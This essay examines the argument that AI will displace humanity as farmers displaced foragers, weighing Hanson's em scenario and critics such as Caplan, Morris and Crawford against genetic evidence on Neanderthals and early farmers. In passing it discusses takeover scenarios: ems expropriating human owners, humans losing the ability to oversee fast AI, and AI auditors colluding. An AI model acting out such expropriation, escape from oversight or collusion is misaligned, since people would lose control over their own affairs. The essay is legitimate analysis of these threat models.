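# The argument that AI will replace humanity as farmers replaced foragers

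## The argument and its variants

The argument that AI will replace humanity as farmers replaced foragers is a forecast by historical analogy. Over the past few million years, the dominant way of life on Earth has changed three times, to human foraging, to farming and to industry, and each time those who kept to the old way lost their dominant position. Some writers expect artificial intelligence to bring the next comparable change and displace humanity. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, gives the fullest statement of the argument in the first two chapters of *The Age of Em* (2016). He writes that people who kept an old era's methods of production were "quickly marginalized and dominated by those who adopted new methods", and he expects the same to happen to the holdouts of the next transition.

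A way of life here means a form of organisation and production that can dominate an era. Foraging, the search for wild food by wandering bands of roughly 20 to 50 people, began with the first humans some two million years ago and prevailed until about 10,000 years ago. Farming, which for Hanson includes herding, then tied people to particular places, mostly villages of 500 to 2,000, where trade and organised war became easier. Industry took hold a few hundred years ago, first in England, and has since moved most people into cities and most workers into waged jobs. Hanson also fits the three eras to a model of economic growth in which output doubles many times faster in each era than in the one before.

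For the next era, Hanson supposes that the first machines able to do nearly all human work will be brain emulations, or ems, which are computer models of particular scanned human brains that behave as those brains would. In this scenario, anyone with the hardware can copy an em, and a typical one thinks about a thousand times faster than a person. Humans are no longer the main inhabitants of the world and live far from the em cities, mostly in comfortable retirement on their investments. That September, Hanson spoke to David Gardner, a co-founder of the investment-advice company The Motley Fool, on Gardner's podcast. In the transcript, Fox Business' *Rule Breaker Investing* (2016), he describes an em economy that doubles every month or so, and agrees when Gardner says that people would still be around but marginalised, as farmers and foragers had been before them.

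The argument does not depend on ems. In *Robin Hanson*, an Info-Tech Research Group podcast interview from about ten years after the book, Hanson gave it in its simplest form: industrialists replaced farmers, farmers replaced foragers, and foragers replaced other primates, so we should expect a more capable new form to dominate in the long run. He called this "a pretty robust prediction".

### The argument in steps

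Hanson doesn't number his premises, but numbering them makes it easier to see which ones the argument depends on most. Below, the incumbent is the population or way of life that dominates before a transition, and the successor is the one that dominates after it.

1. The pattern: in each of the three past transitions a successor displaced the incumbent, and those who kept to the old way of life lost their place.
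2. The cause: they lost it because the new way of life was more productive and grew faster, and not through some accident peculiar to each case.
3. The next case: AI will make possible a way of life that outdoes industry as industry outdid farming, and humanity will stand where the holdouts of earlier eras stood.
4. The conclusion: AI succession will follow, meaning that dominance will pass from humans to AI systems, whether or not humans survive.

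Premise 1 is a claim about the past, so archaeology, genetics and economic history can test it. Even if the evidence supports it, three cases are a small sample, and Hanson calls a review of past changes only a "weak basis" for expectations.

Premise 2 would make the three cases more than a coincidence. Hanson mainly suggests that societies grow by the fastest means they have of spreading innovations, and that each faster means becomes feasible only once the economy has reached a certain size. For farming, he adds that farmers lived more densely than foragers and had the advantage in war. In the Info-Tech Research Group interview, he offers another mechanism, in which the fast-growing part of the world stops needing the slow part. The differences between these causes matter to the loser. A society that spreads inventions faster can absorb its neighbours by teaching them, one that wins wars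 can drive them off, and one that no longer needs them may leave them where they are.

Premise 3 claims both that AI will open a new era and that humanity will be its holdout. The second claim is easier to miss, but the argument depends on it more. Hanson's historical rule concerns people who *resist* new methods. Foragers could take up planting, and many did. The rule applies to humanity as a whole only if people cannot make a comparable change in an AI economy, even if they are willing.

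In the em scenario, a few humans can join the new era. Most ems are copies of the thousand or so humans best suited to em work, and everyone else drops out of the labour market whatever their attitude to the new era. Hanson acknowledges that this breaks a trend in his own history, since he thinks farming shared its gains more widely than the rise of humans had, and industry more widely than farming. With conventional AI, even those thousand cannot join in this way, because the AI is not a copy of particular people. In a 2016 interview with Gardner, carried by Fox Business, Hanson estimated that human-level conventional AI was two to four centuries away at the pace of progress he then saw. In the later interview, he granted that ems would not obviously come first, but still gave them a substantial chance.

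### Extinction, conversion and marginalisation

"Lost their place" is a vague phrase, and the history contains at least three things it could mean.

Extinction means that the incumbent population dies out and leaves few or no descendants, as the Neanderthals did. Hanson estimates that they contributed a few percent of our DNA. Conversion means that the incumbents or their children adopt the new way of life, so the old way of life ends but the population continues. Hanson gave Info-Tech Research Group a rough estimate that, when farming reached a new area, about half of the new farmers were incomers and about half were local foragers who had switched. Marginalisation means that the incumbents survive with a much smaller share of numbers, wealth or power. Many subsistence farmers never sped up to match the Industrial Revolution, and Hanson says industry got its food in other ways and grew without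 them.

If AI is the successor, the same four steps lead to three very different forecasts. If the precedent is extinction, humanity dies out. If it is conversion, people join the new order, perhaps through brain scans or some merger with machines, and lose a set of habits and occupations. If it is marginalisation, people survive as a minority whose prospects depend heavily on what they own. Someone could accept every premise of the argument and still welcome the outcome.

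What counts as evidence also depends on which sense is meant. A region where half the farmers were former foragers is good evidence that farming replaces foraging, but rather poor evidence that farmers replace foragers.

Hanson's practical advice can be divided along the same lines. His first suggestion, a plan for conversion, is to join the winners early and to spread one's family or clan across professions, industries and nations so that some of it ends up in the right place. He also recommends holding a broad portfolio of property, which is a plan for being marginal but comfortable. He points to landowners who missed much of the Industrial Revolution's gains because they kept their rural land when they could have bought into the new factories. Neither plan would help much if AI replaces humans as modern humans replaced the Neanderthals.

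The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing *The Age of Em* for Econlib in June 2016, called Hanson's use of "marginalized" bizarre. He argued that if foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90% of the industrial world's financial assets and housing, nobody would call them marginalised. They would be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge", even if none of them ever ran a company or sat on a board. Hanson's retired humans seem to be in that position. On Caplan's account, robots would dominate them no more than rank-and-file workers dominate shareholders.

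This is a good objection, and it weakens the argument itself as well as its wording. Real foragers and subsistence farmers are few and poor. If humans keep their capital through the em transition, the transition does not repeat what happened to those groups, and the historical pattern gives little support for predicting it. If the pattern does repeat, humans should expect to lose their capital too.

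Hanson gave a partial answer in the comments under Caplan's review. When a reader supposed that humans would control the ems from the beginning, Hanson asked how much control stockholders really have over public firms. Humans could likewise own nearly everything and still make few of the decisions.

Ownership might not last, either. Hanson hopes ems will leave human property alone for the same reasons that workers today do not rob retirees. Theft on that scale would threaten the legal and financial system that everyone relies on, and many workers have ties to particular retirees. Caplan replies that ems would live through millennia in one human year. If each em generation had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year would be around 40%, which implies about a hundred generations a year. The 0.5% is his illustration, not an estimate, and the calculation assumes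 the same risk for every generation, although institutions that have survived fifty generations may be sturdier than new ones. Still, it shows how humans who were marginalised but comfortable could become much worse off within one retirement. Caplan does not expect this, because he thinks ems' makers would select them for docility.

### Builders and outsiders

The fate of past incumbents also depended on whether they were builders or outsiders. Builders are the people among whom the new way of life first arose, and their descendants. Outsiders had no part in creating it and encountered it from outside.

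"Industrialists replaced farmers" can describe different histories. A farmer in northern England in 1700 might have had great-grandchildren who worked in a cotton mill, while the descendants of a farmer on another continent encountered industry through foreign cloth or foreign soldiers. For the English family, the replacement was a change of occupation over some generations, but for the other it could mean anything from adopting industry to dying out. The slogan makes the transition sound like a contest between two peoples, but in the societies that built industry, the industrialists were descended from the farmers.

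Humans are hard to classify in this scheme. They are builders because they create AI systems, which suggests that the fate of outsiders is the wrong precedent. But the builders of farming and industry, or their children, became the successor population. With AI, the successor would be a separate population, unless one counts the machines as descendants, as Hanson does. If the machines are not descendants, humans would be as exposed as any outsider, even though they built them.

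Another fear, which Hanson's host at Info-Tech Research Group raised with him, is that AI might turn out well for only "like six guys" in the United States and perhaps two in China. Hanson thought this absurdly small by historical standards. He guessed aloud that maybe a tenth of the near-humans of their day expanded as *Homo sapiens*, that about half of farmers came from local populations, and that industry included northern Europe first, then the rest of the West and eventually much of the world. These guesses concern how many people share in the success of a winning human coalition, whereas in the bare argument about AI the winners are not a human coalition.

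### Butler, Moravec and Morris

The idea that humans are building their own replacement is much older than the comparison with foragers and farmers. Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, set it out in June 1863 in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch that he signed "Cellarius". He described machines as the newest kingdom, after minerals, plants and animals, and argued that usefulness to humans shapes machines as natural selection shapes living things. He asked what creature would succeed man as the dominant one on earth, and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

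In the terms used above, Butler forecast marginalisation. Man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and would probably live better than in his "present wild state". Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because machines depend on people to feed, repair and reproduce them. He allowed that they might one day reproduce unaided, and noted that human interest pushed in that direction. He ends the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed at once, and adds that if this is impossible, our servitude has already begun. It is hard to say how much of this he meant.

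A century and a quarter later, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) made Butler's proviso the centre of his forecast in *Mind Children*. Humans inherit both genes and a growing body of culture, which they store in nervous systems, libraries and computers. That culture still needs biological people to carry it. Moravec argued that once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture will pass from one generation of machines to the next without us, and our DNA will be "out of a job". He pictured a human race "swept away by the tide of cultural change, usurped by its own artificial progeny", but he did not regard this as oblivion. In the preface to a later book, Moravec (1998) recalled predicting that ten-thousand-dollar personal computers would reach humanlike performance in forty years, which comes to 2028.

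Neither man appeals to the history of foragers and farmers. They argue from what machines are becoming, using premises 2 and 3 without premise 1. Their version therefore doesn't depend on the strength of the historical pattern, but it also lacks the evidence the pattern is supposed to provide that something similar has happened before.

Ian Morris, a historian at Stanford University, draws on a lot of historical evidence but is less sure what it proves. In an interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, he described an index of social development he had built to compare East and West, using measures such as energy use and the size of the largest city. The index rose by about 900 points between the ice age and the present. If recent rates of increase continued for a century, it would reach around 5,000, and Morris doubts that humanity as we know it could survive so much change.

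His argument about machine intelligence draws on older history, in which more intelligent human species repeatedly replaced less intelligent ones. The Neanderthals probably could not have conceived of the threat from *Homo sapiens*, let alone organised against it, and he sees no reason to think people are better placed to understand a threat from machines. He adds that the older human species gave rise to *Homo sapiens* by ordinary reproduction and then went extinct. This may be the closest precedent for creators losing to what they created, although the older species did not know they were creating anything.

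He uses horses as a gentler precedent, though it also ends badly. Their numbers grew enormously after people domesticated them about 5,000 years ago, but the internal combustion engine made them redundant, and their population fell by more than 90% in the twentieth century. Butler, who offered the horse as a reassuring example, wrote before this decline.

Going by the record alone, Morris finds it hard not to conclude that humanity in its present forms is likely to be "extinct really quite soon". He uses the word broadly, so that dying out and turning into something superhuman start to merge. Part of what he calls extinction would therefore count as conversion in this report, although he doubts that a machine intelligence would take much interest in merging with us. He gives little weight to the fact that nearly every species that ever lived has gone extinct, which he calls a truism because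 it leaves out the interesting part, the circumstances.

Morris is also unsure that induction is the right method. In his example, a turkey finds every morning safe for 300-odd days, concludes that every morning is safe, and is killed on Thanksgiving. The usual moral is that a good record proves little about the future, but the same is true of a bad record. Three past transitions cannot settle the outcome of a fourth whose successor would be unlike any of theirs. Morris proposes studying the forces that drive and disrupt the long trends, which makes the argument depend on premise 2 again.

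### A fourth age with people in charge

Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes the study of technological progress, uses the same eras to make a much more optimistic forecast. His *AI can dramatically expand human agency* (2025) divides history into a stone age, an agricultural age and an industrial age. It is the first section of a chapter in his book *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, which the website Freethink serialised. Crawford notes that annual growth in world output was below a hundredth of a percent in the first age, a fraction of a percent in the second and single-digit percentages in the third. A fourth age would bring sustained double-digit growth, and he names AI as the best candidate to start it, because it could do for mental work what engines did for physical work. He cites Hanson's growth model in a note.

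Crawford and Hanson give similar accounts up to this point, but they differ on where people end up. In Crawford's account, people move up the hierarchy as AI improves. The programmer becomes the head of a team of AI programmers, many more people become chief executives, and when AI can do that job too, humanity becomes "the board of directors for the economy and the world".

That is the position of Caplan's shareholder with a say in decisions added, and Hanson's remark about stockholders applies to it. Crawford acknowledges the danger that AI activity could become too fast and complex for people to oversee, so that they gradually lose the ability to command resources or influence events. He answers that AI can also help people to keep up, because AI systems can audit one another and summarise what is going on, provided that they are not all copies of one model that might collude. He writes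 that good outcomes are "not automatic or inevitable" and that people must do the governing themselves. His forecast therefore depends on human control, and the growth figures do not show that people will maintain it.

Crawford and Hanson also count the transitions differently. Crawford's three ages have two transitions between them, and in both, humanity changed its way of life and remained the dominant species. Hanson counts a third, the arrival of humans among the other primates, so his list includes a transition in which other human species disappeared.

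## Modern humans and Neanderthals

Neanderthals were the main human population of Europe and western Asia from about 400,000 years ago until they disappeared about 40,000 years ago. Hanson considers theirs the harshest replacement on the list, and thinks later transitions shared their gains more widely. He counts it under the first transition, the rise of human foraging, but it fits awkwardly there because Neanderthals were also foragers, who hunted, made stone tools and lived in small groups. Their case is evidence about what happens when one population meets another, because whatever ended them, it wasn't a refusal to take up a new way of life.

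### Dating the encounter

The ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated about 500,000 years ago, according to the Max Planck Society's *New timeline for Neandertal gene flow event* (2024). Neanderthals then lived in Eurasia, while modern humans emerged in Africa. Some modern humans reached the Levant early, possibly more than 200,000 years ago, but their lineages seem to have died out. The expansion that gave rise to today's non-Africans came roughly 60,000 years ago and had reached Europe by 45,000 years ago. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) dates the end of the Neanderthals to between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago, so the two populations shared Europe for several thousand years.

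They also had children together, and geneticists can use DNA to estimate when. A child of a Neanderthal and a modern human has one set of chromosomes from each parent. When that child has children, the two sets exchange pieces, so the Neanderthal DNA is passed on in shorter runs, which get shorter with each later generation. Geneticists measure the runs in centimorgans. One centimorgan is a stretch of DNA with about a 1% chance of breaking in each generation, so after *t* generations the average run is roughly 100/*t* centimorgans long. The average is about 1.25 centimorgans after 80 generations and about 0.06 after the 1,600 or so generations between the interbreeding and people alive today.

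Runs that short can date the interbreeding only roughly. In *The Date of Interbreeding between Neandertals and Modern Humans*, Sankararaman, Patterson and colleagues (2012) had only the genomes of present-day Europeans. They used the tendency of neighbouring variants to be inherited together to estimate that the last interbreeding took place between 37,000 and 86,000 years ago.

Bones from soon after the interbreeding give a much narrower range for its date. *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* (Sümer, Rougier and colleagues, 2024) analyses DNA from seven people who lived around 45,000 years ago. Six were found in a cave at Ranis in Germany, and the seventh is known from a skull found at Zlatý kůň in Czechia. The lengths of their stretches of Neanderthal DNA place the interbreeding 56 to 98 generations before they lived, or about 1,600 to 2,800 years at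 29 years per generation. Adding this to the radiocarbon date of the best-preserved Ranis individual gives 45,000 to 49,000 years ago.

Iasi, Chintalapati and colleagues (2024), in *Neanderthal ancestry through time*, extended the measurement to many more people, cataloguing stretches of Neanderthal DNA in 59 ancient individuals, who lived between 45,000 and 2,200 years ago, and in 275 living ones. Because these people lived at many different times after the mixing, the team could test whether it took a single generation or went on for longer. A single extended period, from 50,500 to 43,500 years ago, fitted the data best. The two results agree, though the teams had several members in common and both used the Zlatý kůň skull.

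Every non-African sequenced so far carries Neanderthal DNA from this same episode, so Sümer and colleagues also conclude that the ancestors of them all must still have formed one population at the time. Many of the first modern humans in Eurasia disappeared, as the Neanderthals did. The Ranis and Zlatý kůň people belonged to an early offshoot of that one population. The offshoot numbered a few hundred people and has no living descendants. Early modern humans from Ust'-Ishim in Siberia and Oase in Romania likewise contributed little or nothing to later populations.

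### What a small ancestry share means

Iasi and colleagues estimate that most people outside Africa inherited 1–2% of their genome from Neanderthals, while Sümer and colleagues give 2–3%. Nearly all the rest comes from the people who expanded out of Africa. In a region where everyone had once been Neanderthal, that amounts to near-total replacement of the gene pool.

The share could be the same whether few or many Neanderthals died childless. If 2,000 Neanderthals had joined 98,000 modern humans and everyone had raised equally large families, their descendants would have 2% Neanderthal ancestry, although no group had died out. The figure would be the same if one or two Neanderthals had joined a band of a hundred migrants and all the others had died without children. Population estimates vary too widely to establish which history is more accurate. Those collected in *Pathways at the Iberian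 crossroads* range from 5,000 to 150,000 Neanderthals.

The time and place of the interbreeding are more informative, and they point towards the second history. In *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026) recovered DNA from 27 Neanderthals at sites in Belgium and France. The Neanderthal DNA in living people is slightly closer to that of an individual from Vindija in Croatia than to that of the best-preserved Belgian Neanderthal in the study, so most of the interbreeding probably happened outside northwestern Europe. This interbreeding also ended thousands of years before the last Neanderthals died. There was later interbreeding in Europe, since four early modern humans from Romania and Bulgaria had Neanderthal ancestors only four to ten generations back. But their populations contributed little to the ancestry of people alive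 now, so the last Neanderthals of Europe may have almost no living descendants.

Some earlier Neanderthals, by contrast, are ancestors of billions of people. Natural selection acted on the DNA they passed on mostly within about a hundred generations. It spread some variants that affect immunity and skin colour, and removed all Neanderthal DNA from large stretches of the genome. The overall share of Neanderthal DNA has changed little since then, and was already down to 2.9% in the Ranis and Zlatý kůň genomes from about 45,000 years ago. It is fair to say that the Neanderthals went extinct as a population, as long as this allows for the few who joined modern human groups.

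### Why the Neanderthals disappeared

Amadei and colleagues sort the proposed explanations for the Neanderthals' disappearance into four groups, which can overlap: competition with modern humans, the weakness of small populations, changes in the environment, and absorption through interbreeding. The argument about AI depends on an explanation in which a more capable form displaces a less capable one.

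Competition with modern humans is the obvious explanation for the Neanderthals' disappearance. Its supporters credit modern humans with better hunting, a broader diet, or superior minds and social organisation. The timing is the best evidence for it, because Neanderthals had lived through several hundred thousand years of changing climate and then vanished within a few thousand years of modern humans' arrival in Europe. There is no firm evidence of fighting, but competition could have eliminated the Neanderthals without it. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* cites the old ecological principle that two species with the same niche cannot coexist in a uniform environment. Under this principle one species will disappear, but it need not be the less intelligent one.

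Researchers have struggled to establish what advantage modern humans had. Archaeologists still disagree about which of the period's stone-tool traditions Neanderthals made and which modern humans made. The makers of the tradition found at Ranis, which stretched across central and northwestern Europe, were uncertain until researchers tested DNA from bones found with the tools. If the tools alone can't identify their makers, they are poor evidence that one group was far ahead. Inferring that modern humans were more capable from the fact that they survived also risks circular reasoning, and their failures are evidence too. Modern humans were in the Levant over 100,000 years ago but died out there, and Neanderthals outlasted them by tens of thousands of years. The decisive ability may have appeared later, or the later migrants may simply have been more numerous.

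A second group of explanations does not involve competition with modern humans. In a small, scattered population, relatives interbreed, people struggle to find mates, and a few bad years or a run of male births can wipe it out. Amadei and colleagues cite earlier modelling in which such effects could drive Neanderthals extinct without modern humans. The genetic evidence for this is mixed. Neanderthals from the Altai mountains in Siberia carry long stretches of identical DNA from both parents, a sign of mating between close relatives. Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, studied DNA that passes only from mother to child and found that most late Neanderthals in Europe descended from one maternal branch, which diversified about 65,000 years ago, probably in southwestern France. This suggests that the population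 had shrunk into a refuge and then spread out again with little genetic diversity.

The Belgian genome fits less well with genetic decay. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found no sign of recent inbreeding in it, and harmful mutations were not significantly more common in late Neanderthals than in early ones. With only five high-quality Neanderthal genomes, they could have missed a modest increase, but a steep decline looks unlikely. Modern human pioneers were hardly better off. Long stretches of identical DNA make up 5.2% and 7.2% of the two best genomes from Ranis and Zlatý kůň, compared with 7.0% of the Vindija Neanderthal's. But the pioneers had a larger population behind them, which could send more people when a group failed. If Neanderthals disappeared mainly because there were few of them, the case supports the view that larger populations replace smaller ones, but is little evidence that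 more able populations replace less able ones.

Climate also seems insufficient as a complete explanation. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* reports that the territory suitable for Neanderthals held steady or grew while their population fell. It suggests that scattered groups may have been stuck in worsening regions, such as Iberia, unable to reach better land in central Europe or exchange mates with other groups. This is plausible, but the period it covers ended some 10,000 years before the Neanderthals died out. In any case, if a harsh climate killed them, they died out through bad luck, and a rival may then have moved into the empty land.

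In the absorption account, Neanderthals disappear by interbreeding with modern humans. Amadei and colleagues model small Neanderthal tribes that receive occasional immigrants from a far larger modern human population, with neither group fitter than the other. Between arrivals, mating mixes the two groups' gene variants without changing their proportions. If immigrants make up a fraction *m* of the tribe at each arrival, the Neanderthal share of the gene pool after *n* arrivals is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. At an illustrative rate of 1% per generation, that share would fall below 2% in about 390 generations, or some 11,000 years. The model itself gives 10,000 to 30,000 years for almost complete replacement.

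That is rather longer than the overlap in Europe. A more serious difficulty is that if modern humans had been trickling into Neanderthal tribes, late Neanderthals should have had recent modern human ancestors. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues count 16 Neanderthals from the last 50,000 years with usable nuclear DNA, and none shows any sign of such ancestry. Yet all 13 sequenced modern humans from Eurasia older than 40,000 years carry Neanderthal DNA. Simulations by Tsoupas, Quilodrán and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe*, also point to strong barriers to interbreeding, because they reproduce the way Neanderthal ancestry varies across the continent only when such barriers are included.

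*A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure* confirms that genes flowed from early modern humans into Neanderthals around 200,000 years ago. Neanderthals survived for another 160,000 years after that. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues raise the possibility that children of mixed couples mostly grew up among modern humans, in which case absorption could still have played a part. Even then, the larger population would have absorbed the smaller one whatever their abilities.

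Several of these causes most likely acted together, as modern humans put pressure on a smaller, fragmented Neanderthal population. The arrival of modern humans probably mattered a great deal. But only in some versions of the competition account did they prevail because they were more capable, and the genetic evidence isn't yet enough to distinguish that from an advantage in numbers. The case is good evidence that one human population can replace another almost completely, but much weaker evidence about the reason.

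### A sister lineage

The family tree, leaving out the interbreeding, looks like this:

```
Common ancestors, about 500,000 years ago
├── Population in Africa ── modern humans ── everyone alive today
└── Ancestors of Neanderthals and Denisovans
    ├── Neanderthals ── disappeared about 40,000 years ago
    └── Denisovans ── also extinct
```

Denisovans were an Asian group that researchers identified from DNA in 2010. Across the whole genome, Denisovans and Neanderthals are closer to each other than either is to us. But DNA inherited only from the mother places Neanderthals closer to modern humans, which Fotiadou and colleagues attribute to the early gene flow from Africa into Neanderthals.

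On either tree, Neanderthals are a sister lineage of modern humans. They contributed a small share of our ancestry through interbreeding but had no part in producing the population that replaced them, so in the wider argument they count as outsiders. The closest match to the builders is the African population from which modern humans came, and modern humans did not displace it, because they were its descendants.

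The two relations are easy to confuse. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who won the 2024 Turing Award, confused them in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025). After Patel compared advanced AI to a future generation of more capable humans, Sutton asked whether he was thinking that "maybe we are like the Neanderthals that give rise to Homo sapiens", and that *Homo sapiens* might give rise to a new group in turn. Patel replied, "Something like that."

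Sutton was paraphrasing someone else's idea on the spot, so the slip is forgivable, but it makes the Neanderthals sound like a known case of parents displaced by their offspring. Neanderthals were displaced, but they did not give rise to *Homo sapiens*. Sutton's sentence combines their fate with the role of the African population that did, which lost nothing by it.

Ian Morris's point that older human species gave rise to *Homo sapiens* and then went extinct also needs care, because a species can end by changing into the next over thousands of generations, without any generation of parents losing anything to its children. Some branches of the ancestral population may well have died out while another became modern humans, as Hanson supposes. In that case, the people who lost out would have been cousins of those who gave rise to *Homo sapiens*.

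## The foragers who invented farming

Farming shows what can happen to people who create what replaces them, because foragers invented it and it ended foraging almost everywhere. The Neanderthals are a poorer guide, since they had no part in producing the people who replaced them. Farming was a defeat for its inventors only if the first farmers came from somewhere else, or if the inventors and their descendants ended up worse off. Geneticists could not properly check where the first farmers came from until about ten years ago, when they began to get enough DNA from the dense bone around the inner ear to study people who had died in warm countries.

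### From gathering to dependence on crops

People took up farming independently in several parts of the world. The best-studied case is the Fertile Crescent, an arc running north from the southern Levant (today's Israel and Jordan) through eastern Anatolia and northern Mesopotamia, then east into the Zagros Mountains on the border of Iraq and Iran. *Out-of-Anatolia* (Koptekin, Dilek and colleagues, 2025) dates the change there to between about 11,000 and 7000 BCE, a span of roughly 140 generations, so nobody lived through more than a tiny part of it.

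First, some foragers settled down. The Natufians, who lived in the southern Levant between about 12,000 and 9800 BCE, stayed in one place for much of the year while living on wild food. By about 9000 BCE there were villages of settled foragers in much of the Fertile Crescent and in central Anatolia. People who don't move camp can store food and build heavier houses. They can also have children at shorter intervals, since they don't have to carry them from camp to camp.

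The next step was cultivation, the sowing and tending of plants that are still wild. Feldman, Fernández-Domínguez and colleagues (2019) date the beginnings of agriculture to as early as 10,000 to 9000 BCE in *Late Pleistocene human genome suggests a local origin for the first farmers*, so the first cultivators lived at the same time as villagers who still lived by hunting and gathering. Sowing a patch of wild wheat near the village added to a forager's diet and required little commitment.

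Domestication is a change in the plant or animal itself. Ears of wild wheat shatter when they ripen and scatter their seed. A few mutant plants keep their grain, which is a serious defect in the wild. But a person with a sickle gathers more grain from these plants and sows some of it the following year. After enough harvests, the mutants make up most of the crop, which can no longer spread without people. Farmers can cause this change without intending it. Broushaki, Thomas and colleagues (2016) write in *Early Neolithic genomes from the eastern Fertile Crescent* that domestication had no single centre, because different domestic species appeared in different parts of the Fertile Crescent. *The genetics of an early Neolithic pastoralist from the Zagros, Iran*, for example, describes an economy based on goat herding at Ganj Dareh about 10,000 years ago.

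Dependence on crops came last. By the early seventh millennium BCE, people across the Fertile Crescent were founding villages with pottery, herds and full-scale agriculture. They now got most of their food from farming and herding, and supplemented it with wild food.

### The ancestors of the first farmers

These dates fit two different histories. One group might have invented farming, multiplied and pushed the other foragers out of the region. Or the foragers in each place might have taken up farming themselves. Archaeologists can't easily tell which happened from tools and houses, since people can copy a neighbour's designs as well as bring their own when they move.

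Feldman and colleagues tested the two histories in central Anatolia. They recovered DNA from a man who lived at Pınarbaşı around 13,300 BCE, thousands of years before anyone farmed there, and from five people who lived between about 8300 and 7800 BCE in the early farming village of Boncuklu. They modelled the villagers as a mixture of two source populations, in proportions α and 1 − α. If the first source has a genetic similarity of *a* to some outside population and the second has *b*, the mixture should have a similarity of α*a* + (1 − α)*b*. The team repeated the comparison with several outside populations and looked for one value of α that fitted them all.

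In the best fit, 89.7% of the villagers' ancestry came from people related to the Pınarbaşı man, and the rest from people related to the early farmers of Iran. The standard error is 3.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of about 82% to 97%. A model with no outside ancestry fitted significantly worse. *The spatiotemporal patterns of major human admixture events during the European Holocene* also found that the same two sources could account for the early Anatolian farmers, but it used the same method.

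Koptekin and colleagues put the local share at only about 65%. They used a different second source, early villagers from Çayönü in Upper Mesopotamia. If the people of Çayönü were genetically closer to the Anatolians than the Iranians were, they would have had to contribute more ancestry to produce the same shift, which could explain much of the disagreement. On either estimate, most of the villagers' ancestors were local foragers. Those foragers were themselves mixed. Nina Marchi, a geneticist at the University of Bern, explains in Popular Archaeology's *The genetic origins of the world’s first farmers clarified* that the first Anatolian farmers came from a population in which European and Near Eastern hunter-gatherers had mixed.

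Farming reached central Anatolia by about 8300 BCE, probably a thousand years or so after it began in the Fertile Crescent proper, and Feldman and colleagues think that local foragers adopted ideas, plants and technology from elsewhere. The Levant and the Zagros are closer to the origin, so they are better places to look for the foragers who invented farming.

The first farmers of the southern Levant seem to have descended mostly from the Natufians, the foragers who lived there before them. Estimates of the Natufian share of the farmers' ancestry range from about two-thirds to about four-fifths, and the rest came from people related to the Anatolians. The higher figure is from Feldman and colleagues, who added two early farmers from Israel and Jordan to the sample. Their estimate of the Anatolian share, 18.2%, has a standard error of 6.4 percentage points, so the two estimates may be consistent.

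The evidence from the Zagros is less direct. Broushaki and colleagues sequenced four early genomes, three from Tepe Abdul Hosein and a much better-preserved one from Wezmeh Cave, dated to 7455–7082 BCE. They estimate that the ancestors of these people separated from those of the early Anatolian farmers 46,000 to 77,000 years ago, so the Zagros farmers can't have been recent migrants from Anatolia. But the closest known foragers, from the Caucasus, were not the Zagros farmers' direct ancestors, and the team doesn't estimate how much of the farmers' ancestry was local. The best evidence of continuity is that a probable forager from Hotu Cave in northern Iran groups genetically with the first Zagros farmers.

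David Reich and other geneticists concluded from results like these that people around the Fertile Crescent had become farmers independently, according to the New York Times (2016). "Independently" may be too strong, because seeds, goats and advice can travel without leaving a trace in human DNA, and Koptekin and colleagues note that the Zagros was in cultural contact with the rest of the region. But the genomes do rule out a single farming people that overran all the others in the region where farming began.

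They don't show that every forager family took up farming, because, as with the Neanderthals, the number of families that died out can't be worked out from an ancestry share. If only a few families had founded the farming population, however, their descendants should have many short stretches of DNA in which both copies of a chromosome are identical. The Wezmeh genome has fewer of these short stretches than any other ancient genome in the comparison, which suggests a relatively large ancestral population of foragers. Its few very long stretches point to marriage between relatives or a more recent fall in numbers. The population clearly continued, but it is unknown how evenly its families contributed to later generations.

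Their descendants were still in the region long afterwards. *Ancient DNA indicates 3,000 years of genetic continuity* describes a man from the eastern foothills of the Zagros who lived in the fifth millennium BCE and descended from farmers related to those of Ganj Dareh and Wezmeh. Among the living groups that Broushaki and colleagues compared, Iranian Zoroastrians share the most DNA with the Wezmeh individual. The team's simulations reject complete continuity between the early farmers and modern people of the region, so some replacement did occur, but after farming had taken hold.

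### Adoption without migration in western Anatolia

Farming began outside western Anatolia. Koptekin and colleagues added 30 ancient genomes from western and central Anatolia to 408 published ones to find out how farming reached western Anatolia's foragers.

The oldest of the new genomes comes from Girmeler, in the southwest, and dates to 7738–7597 BCE. People there lived in permanent buildings with plastered floors, fished, used sickle blades and had the kinds of wheat that early farmers grew. Much of this resembles life in the villages of central Anatolia. Yet the Girmeler individual had none of the eastern ancestry found in those villages, and was genetically almost indistinguishable from the Pınarbaşı man, who lived more than five thousand years earlier. The researchers conclude that local people took up settled life and some farming practices through contact with their neighbours, with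 no visible genetic mixing.

This finding rests on one person's genome, which is very incomplete. Its average coverage is 0.11, so the team could read only about a tenth of it even once. A small amount of eastern ancestry could go unnoticed in such data, and other people in the village may have had more. Even if this person was typical, Girmeler was not a fully agricultural village. It is therefore evidence that foragers borrowed parts of the new way of life before they met many farmers, but not that they completed the change alone.

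The later genomes, by contrast, show that nearly everyone in the full farming villages that spread across western Anatolia after about 7000 BCE had both local and eastern ancestry. Newcomers had joined with descendants of the foragers instead of simply driving them out. This mixed population later carried farming into Europe.

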